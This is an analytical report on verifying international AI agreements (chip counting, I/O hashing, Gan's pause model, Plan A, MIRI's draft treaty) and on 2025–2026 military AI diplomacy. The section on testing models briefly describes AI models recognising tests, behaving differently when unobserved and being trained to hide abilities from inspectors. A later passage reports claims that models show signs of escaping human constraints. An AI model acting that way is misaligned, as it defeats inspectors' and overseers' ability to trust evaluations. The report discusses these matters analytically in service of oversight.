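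Two studies use these facts to argue that verification is possible. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on the history of nuclear arms control and stresses quick detection of violations and rules that governments can update as technology changes. Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use for audits.

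### Counting chips and checking their work

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspections could start at once if states allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. The study also recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, where inspectors might see other secrets. Chips that report their own location could reduce the need for visits, but that technology is at an early stage.

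The count of chips would have to be nearly complete. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do 10²² training operations in about a week. At that rate, they would take about two years to do 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the number the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But 1,600 chips, costing about $50 million, could do it in about a week.

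Inspectors could know where the chips are without knowing what they are used for. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the amount of compute used to train a model or the share of chips that serve customers, are little help in detecting whether a state is secretly breaking other rules. Inspectors would need some record of what the chips computed, but developers would not want to hand over their models or their customers' data.

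*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep such a record without disclosing it. Devices on every cable into or out of a data centre would compute a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data are altered but does not reveal them. An auditor could later ask for the data behind some of the hashes. A secure facility would check the data and report only whether the work was allowed. Lawfare describes the wider set of techniques for checking a computation without revealing private data, which could ease the trade-off between transparency and security.

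Auditors could check a random sample of the recorded jobs instead of all of them. If 1 per cent of the jobs broke the rules, checking 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If only one in 10,000 did, the chance would be about 3 per cent. Sampling should therefore catch a large training run, which takes up much of a data centre's time, but it could easily miss a short run that adapted an existing model for targeting. For this reason, compute verification suits an agreement on superintelligence much better than one on military AI.

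Much of this equipment still has to be developed and installed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends six layers of verification, so a state that defeated one method would still have to get past the others.

### Testing the models themselves

States could instead agree to limit what AI models can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer this, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Inspectors would have to test finished models, and by then a dangerous one might already exist.

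Tests are also less reliable because advanced models can sometimes recognise them. A model that suspects a test might behave just as well outside it, but inspectors could not assume so. A government that wanted to cheat could also train a model to hide an ability from inspectors. Tests can still prove that a model is dangerous, but a pass is weak evidence that it is safe.

### Chip licences as a control without a treaty

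Even without a treaty, the United States has limited the spread of its most advanced AI chips since 2022 by requiring licences to export them to China. Licensing has to cover remote use as well as shipments, because a Chinese company could otherwise rent the chips in a data centre abroad.

The US can license chip exports without China's consent or inspectors on Chinese soil. American officials mainly need to know who buys the chips and who uses them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the US export control agency track chip sales and that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Good sales records would help with licensing and also with verification, because treaty inspectors could use them to trace chips that a state had not declared.

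But licences alone give China nothing in return for restraint, and they give it a reason to make its own chips. Huawei already designs AI chips and SMIC, another Chinese company, manufactures them. As China buys fewer American chips, American sales records will cover a smaller share of the chips it has.

### How long a pause could last

Even if two states could verify a pause in AI development, each would still have to find it worthwhile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the choice between pausing and advancing for a leader and a follower six months behind. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of advanced AI at 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half of that control, worth 2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Each country's payoff is the chance of survival multiplied by the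 value of what it would then have, minus a cost of 0.8 for advancing or 0.2 for pausing.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival pauses (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses and its rival advances (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and each get 1.0. Monitoring can change the outcome if it exposes a secret advance within the response window, while the other country can still restart its own programme. If monitoring would expose a cheating country an average of m times per month and the window lasts w months, the chance of going undetected throughout the window is e^(−mw). A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time and 1.0 if its rival does and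 restarts.

Complying is at least as good as cheating if 2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw), so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. At that minimum, the chance of detection within the window is about 32 per cent. The window is 12 months when the pause begins, so m must be at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032.

In the model, countries accept monitoring only if it costs them no more than they gain from a joint pause. A monitoring level of m costs each country 27m, and each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so the highest m both will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives a critical response window of 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

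The window shrinks because both countries' compute keeps growing. Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A follower that starts a secret programme later in the pause therefore has more compute and takes less time to catch up with the paused leader, even though the gap between their models has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Least m that deters cheating | Highest m both will pay for | Can the pause hold? |
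|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.056 | No |

The window falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which the pause can hold in the model. The agreement can last longer if it also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game raises C to about 2.6, lowers the critical window to 5.44 months and moves the last date to month 25.5.

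Halving the cost of monitoring helps more. The critical window is then 3.45 months, and the pause can hold through month 31.8. After that, the game no longer applies, because the 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries cannot sustain a pause at all. If the leader needs two months to restart, the pause can hold only through month 10.9, instead of month 18.9.

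### What Gan assumes and leaves out

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. He also chose the risks in the payoff table, the costs and the growth rate of compute. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project. Different assumptions can change the dates greatly. If compute doubles every three months, the pause can hold only until month 10.9. In the main example, the follower always has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. If that window shrinks too, the last date may fall to month 12.4.

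The model leaves out the damage to a country's security when inspections expose its secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If this damage were as large as the cost of monitoring for each country, the total burden would double and no agreement would be possible. Leaving it out probably makes an agreement look easier to reach than it is. The model also leaves out false alarms, changes in investment during the pause and the chance to renew the agreement. Repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, because each country would have more to lose by cheating.

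A 32 per cent chance of detection may be enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that fears permanent defeat would probably want more. Even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring both countries will pay for gives only about a 49 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time. A 90 per cent chance would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the pause.

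The model may also overstate the incentive to cheat, because it counts a follower that overtakes the paused leader as having won. In Gan's simulation, however, the leader restarts when the pause ends and still reaches the final level of capability first. A breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack.

Greater fear of catastrophe can make a pause harder to sustain. If racing is dangerous enough, the leader will prefer to stay paused even after discovering a rival's secret advance, so its threat to restart will not deter cheating. When Gan uses the much higher risks from his simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause can hold only from then until month 10.4.

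A close race is harder to pause than an unequal one. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. The two could not begin a pause unless monitoring became much cheaper.

American export controls could help an agreement by giving the United States more time to respond, but they could also hinder one by making it less attractive to China. In the model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader's work lengthens it to 14.9 months, so better security against theft may help more than chip controls. But if the leader would win 55 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from a pause and has more reason to cheat. The last date then falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

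### Plan A

In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown". In the scenario, they reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume development towards superintelligence in 2040.

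*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides could audit. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections. AI companies would still train and sell models, but only up to a capability ceiling that the two countries would raise together. They would publish their research methods but keep customers' conversations private.

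Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country using the other 1.5 per cent for a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It also predicts that the agreement will eventually break down and that better chips and methods will make secret training easier. It therefore aims to finish the necessary safety research within a decade or so, with help from AI systems that work as well as top human researchers.

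*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* proposes making the growth in compute reversible. If the deal collapsed, the two countries would destroy the data centres they had built since signing it. Each might hold a switch that could disable the other's new data centres, or they might build them in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. These measures would undo much of the compute growth that shortens Gan's response window, but only after someone had discovered the cheating. A government might also hesitate to let its rival switch off computers that its own economy had come to depend on.

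Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than any Gan found sustainable. But Gan assumes that a cheating country can use its normal research programme, whereas under Plan A it would have only its hidden chips. In his model, research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so a country with 1.5 per cent of its usual compute would do its own research at about 12 per cent of the usual speed. It could still learn from research that other countries had to publish, so its overall progress would slow by less.

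*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. Even if each government can see what the other is doing, they still need a way to decide when to raise the ceiling and what to do if they disagree. Other readers worry that open research would help someone discover a way to build AI with far fewer chips. The AI Futures Project replies that the plan does try to slow the discovery of better methods, partly by making companies publish what they find, which gives them less reason to race.

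### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tried to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues argue that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a few years at most before somebody else did.

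The draft sets these limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's R1 model used about four times as many.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to modify an existing model. This covers powerful models that developers have already published and cannot recall.
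- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored data centre within 120 days.
- Researchers may not work on methods that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

The ban on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to do without it, but they think it is necessary because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a developer at the 10²⁴ limit could train a model that would need 27 times as much compute today. Eventually, ordinary computers might be enough. Research is harder to check than chips, which inspectors can count, so governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and their own intelligence. This may be manageable if, as Scher and colleagues estimate, only thousands or tens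 of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

Unlike Plan A, the draft spells out how the parties would make decisions. A council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body that runs the inspections. The head of that body could tighten a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either country could therefore block a lower limit even if better methods had made the old one unsafe.

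Hidden chips would be more dangerous under this draft than under Plan A. If a country had the equivalent of ten million H100s and hid 1.5 per cent of them, those 150,000 chips could do more than 90 times the permitted 10²⁴ operations in a week at MIRI's estimated speed. A secret project of that size could soon train a model far beyond any that the MIRI draft allowed. It might still lag behind legal models under Plan A, because those would keep improving until 2035.

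Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in use would shorten the time in which other countries could stop a breakout. Destroying the chips and the factories might extend that time to a decade or more, but it would also deprive people of useful AI. The draft would instead require the chips to be gathered in monitored places where other states could disable them. States that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions first, then sabotage or force if those failed.

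The draft accepts that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. Plan A puts the chance of its proposal, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. He expects this to slow China as well, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. Scher and colleagues would start with information exchanges and other confidence-building measures, then add limits as political support grew.

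## What states have agreed on military AI so far

No treaty in force specifically limits military AI, although the general laws of war apply to every weapon. Since 2023 governments have issued declarations, voted on resolutions and held talks, but none of these is legally binding.

| Date | Step | What it asks of states | The United States, China and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | Test systems, train users, be able to switch systems off | The United States launched it; China and Russia stayed out |
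| November 2024 | Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi | Keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China only |
| Late 2025 | UN committee votes on military AI and on AI in nuclear command | Address the risks of both | The United States and Russia opposed both resolutions |
| February 2026 | Declaration at a summit in A Coruña, Spain | Use military AI responsibly | The United States and China declined to sign; the organisers did not invite Russia |
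| September 2026 | Agreement on an AI dialogue | Exchange views and set up a channel for AI incidents | The United States and China only |
| November 2026 | Mandate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Draft an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028 | All three accepted it |

### Declarations and votes from 2023 to 2025

More than 50 countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They pledged to review new AI weapons for legality, test them throughout their service life, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version included a promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the final text does not.

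The declaration may prevent some accidents, but it hardly changes any security condition. Most of its supporters are American allies or partners with little reason to fear each other's weapons, and outsiders cannot check whether they comply. It also does not bind later governments, and Hegseth has been looking for rules to drop.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries would probably have kept human control anyway, since automating the launch decision would gain them little. But China had not made such a commitment before, so American planners learned something about its intentions. Neither side can verify that the other is keeping the commitment. Both also remain free to use AI to analyse warnings and draft options, where an error could still mislead a president.

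The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. Such resolutions are recommendations. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to start negotiating. Later that year, 156 states backed another resolution, which urged the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a ban.

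The United States and Russia opposed two wider resolutions in a UN committee that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The first, on military AI in general, passed by 166 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The second, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. Of the states taking part, 31 per cent voted against the nuclear resolution or abstained, and 6 per cent did so on the general one.

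These votes gave governments some evidence about each other's motives, though they did not limit any weapons. The United States had voted for the first resolution on military AI in 2024, under Biden, so its opposition a year later suggested that it now wanted fewer constraints. The evidence is weak, because a state gives up very little by voting and may object to a resolution's wording rather than its aim.

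### The summit in Spain

The Netherlands started a series of summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action, but neither signed the A Coruña declaration. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* argues that their refusal made other countries hesitate. Russia was not invited to A Coruña because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Just Security (2026), although CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* lists it among the states that refused to sign.

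Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". They want responsible limits but fear that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit them. That outcome, S, is the worst one in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. If most governments are in an assurance game, better information about their rivals might be enough to bring them to an agreement. A voluntary declaration provides very little of that information, because nobody can check whether its signatories follow it.

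Separate UN talks on military AI in Geneva produced no consensus either. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), delegates discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Many insisted that only people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Kenya plans to host the next summit on responsible military AI in April 2027.

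### The American-Chinese dialogue

US and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry.

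Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. These terms come from *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and match the Reuters report in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries had launched a new AI dialogue, according to Sputnik International's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). By early December neither government appeared to have published any results from a November round.

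Global Brief's *The Geneva AI Accord* (2026) describes a signed treaty in which the United States and China banned autonomous lethal weapons, but the report is not credible and appears to be invented. Xinhua's account mentions no such treaty, and in November the United States was still resisting negotiations on binding rules for these weapons. The article also quotes a defence analyst named Sarah Connor, who shares her name with the heroine of the *Terminator* films.

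Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to attend, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to reveal little. Trade officials are also unlikely to negotiate limits on drones or nuclear command systems, which are matters for the armed forces.

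The incident channel is the part of the dialogue most likely to change a security condition, because it could help each state learn what its rival has done. Suppose an AI agent attacks an American network, and American officials think it 40 per cent likely that China ordered the attack. They learn nothing from a denial if China would deny it either way. But suppose an innocent China would hand over convincing computer records 80 per cent of the time, while a guilty one could fake them 20 per cent of the time. If convincing records arrive, the chance that China ordered the attack falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.48), or about 14 per cent. The channel's value therefore depends on whether the two governments are willing to send evidence through it.

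### The 2026 Review Conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 agreement to which states add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. If each party independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be about 28 per cent (0.99¹²⁸). The convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

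A group of government experts prepared for the conference by meeting for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a report by consensus. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting that month, records the chair's description of what the group agreed:

- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons;
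- confirmation that the laws of war apply to them;
- a requirement for human judgement and control;
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The characterisation could matter most for arms control, because states cannot limit a weapon until they agree what it is. The American delegate said that such agreement had "long eluded us". But none of the elements the chair described would let one state inspect another's weapons. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute and removed important paragraphs. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on how people should exercise control.

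Governments then disagreed about what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. In October a group of 50 states that included France, Germany and Italy also called for a strict negotiating mandate. The group planned to hold 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and have a draft protocol ready that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The United States preferred a five-year mandate to work on a non-binding agreement, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's summary of a Reuters report (*Reuters*, 2026).

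The conference opened on 16 November and ended on 21 November after an all-night session. The parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the legal news service Jurist, they will not decide whether the instrument should be binding until the group has drafted it. The timetable is shorter than the United States had wanted, but supporters of a treaty did not get a commitment to binding rules.

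Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up 77 per cent of its membership, enough to carry a decision under almost any rule except consensus. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) reports that the coalition gives a higher figure of 130 supporters worldwide and that its director put the number of opponents at about a dozen.

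Accounts differ over who blocked a stronger mandate. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, names Russia, while Jurist names both Russia and the United States. One objector can block a mandate under a consensus rule, so the outcome does not show whether the United States would have blocked it without Russia.

### The reasons governments gave

In September the Russian delegate said that the laws of war already covered weapons with AI, and that he had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. In November Russia also raised procedural objections.

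Nobody disputes that the existing laws apply, but they may not be specific enough for a commander to know how much control a person must keep. In 1995, the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had made such weapons a normal part of its arsenal. This shows that a preventive ban is possible, but blinding lasers were of limited military use, whereas armed forces expect autonomous weapons to be very useful.

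The American delegate asked for more time and more frequent meetings, partly to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practices to build confidence. During the conference, the United States said it preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Rivals could learn something from such exchanges about how each armed force tests its weapons, but a state could leave out whatever it wanted to hide.

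China's brief statement supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. This commits China to very little, although it sounds more favourable to regulation than the Russian position. In a 2022 paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so they would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on it.

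India asked for enough time to continue deliberations and warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research. It also said that states "inhabit different security realities". India has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, so it has good reason to fear being the only one of the three to restrain its military AI.

Supporters of a treaty mostly gave humanitarian and legal reasons. The Red Cross argues in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that people who use these weapons are unlikely to know exactly who or what they will hit. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects people cannot understand, predict or control. Austria said that without common rules, many different national interpretations could undermine the law. It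 also thought another round of discussion would settle nothing.

These are strong arguments for rules, but they do not answer the military objection. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* summarises the case that the weapons could react faster than people, make fewer errors and keep soldiers out of danger. A government that believes this will want to know how it would detect a rival breaking the rules.

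### What the mandate can achieve

The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward", according to the official statement reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate". The UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

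The Swiss view is a reasonable judgement of the diplomacy, since the group can now draft an instrument instead of only discussing its elements. But the mandate has not yet changed states' security conditions, because no state has to disclose, test or give up a weapon while the experts draft, and armed forces will keep buying drones. If the final text is binding but has no inspections, rivals will still be unsure about each other's software.

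Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without a veto. The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned in March that some countries might do this, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. States did this with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Most of the world gave up landmines as a result, but several European members have recently withdrawn from the treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less acceptable, but it could lose members in the same way because it would not reassure a state with a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, opposed moving the talks because it feared deepening divisions.

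### Pressure at home

In the United States, calls for restraint in 2026 were mainly about superintelligence, not the weapons that armies use now. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. In November Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

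That month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay is good evidence that the party takes the danger seriously enough to discuss it openly, but much weaker evidence that China would accept limits on its own projects.

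Domestic pressure can change a government's payoffs, just as lobbying for arms can. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each government gets 4 for advancing alone (T), 3 if both hold back (C), 2 if both advance (R) and 1 for holding back alone (S). Suppose that advancing would cost the American government 1.5 in lost votes or legal penalties. Its T falls to 2.5 and its R to 0.5, so restraint is then its best choice whatever China does. If the Chinese government faces the same pressure, both hold back and get 3 each. If it does not, China advances and gets 4, while the United States gets 1.

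Opponents of limits fear this last outcome, as Vice President Vance did when he warned against a pause. Their argument is strong against a ban that the United States would keep regardless of what China did, but weaker against one that took effect only once China had adopted an equivalent ban. In that case, the United States would fall behind only if China cheated and American officials failed to find out in time.
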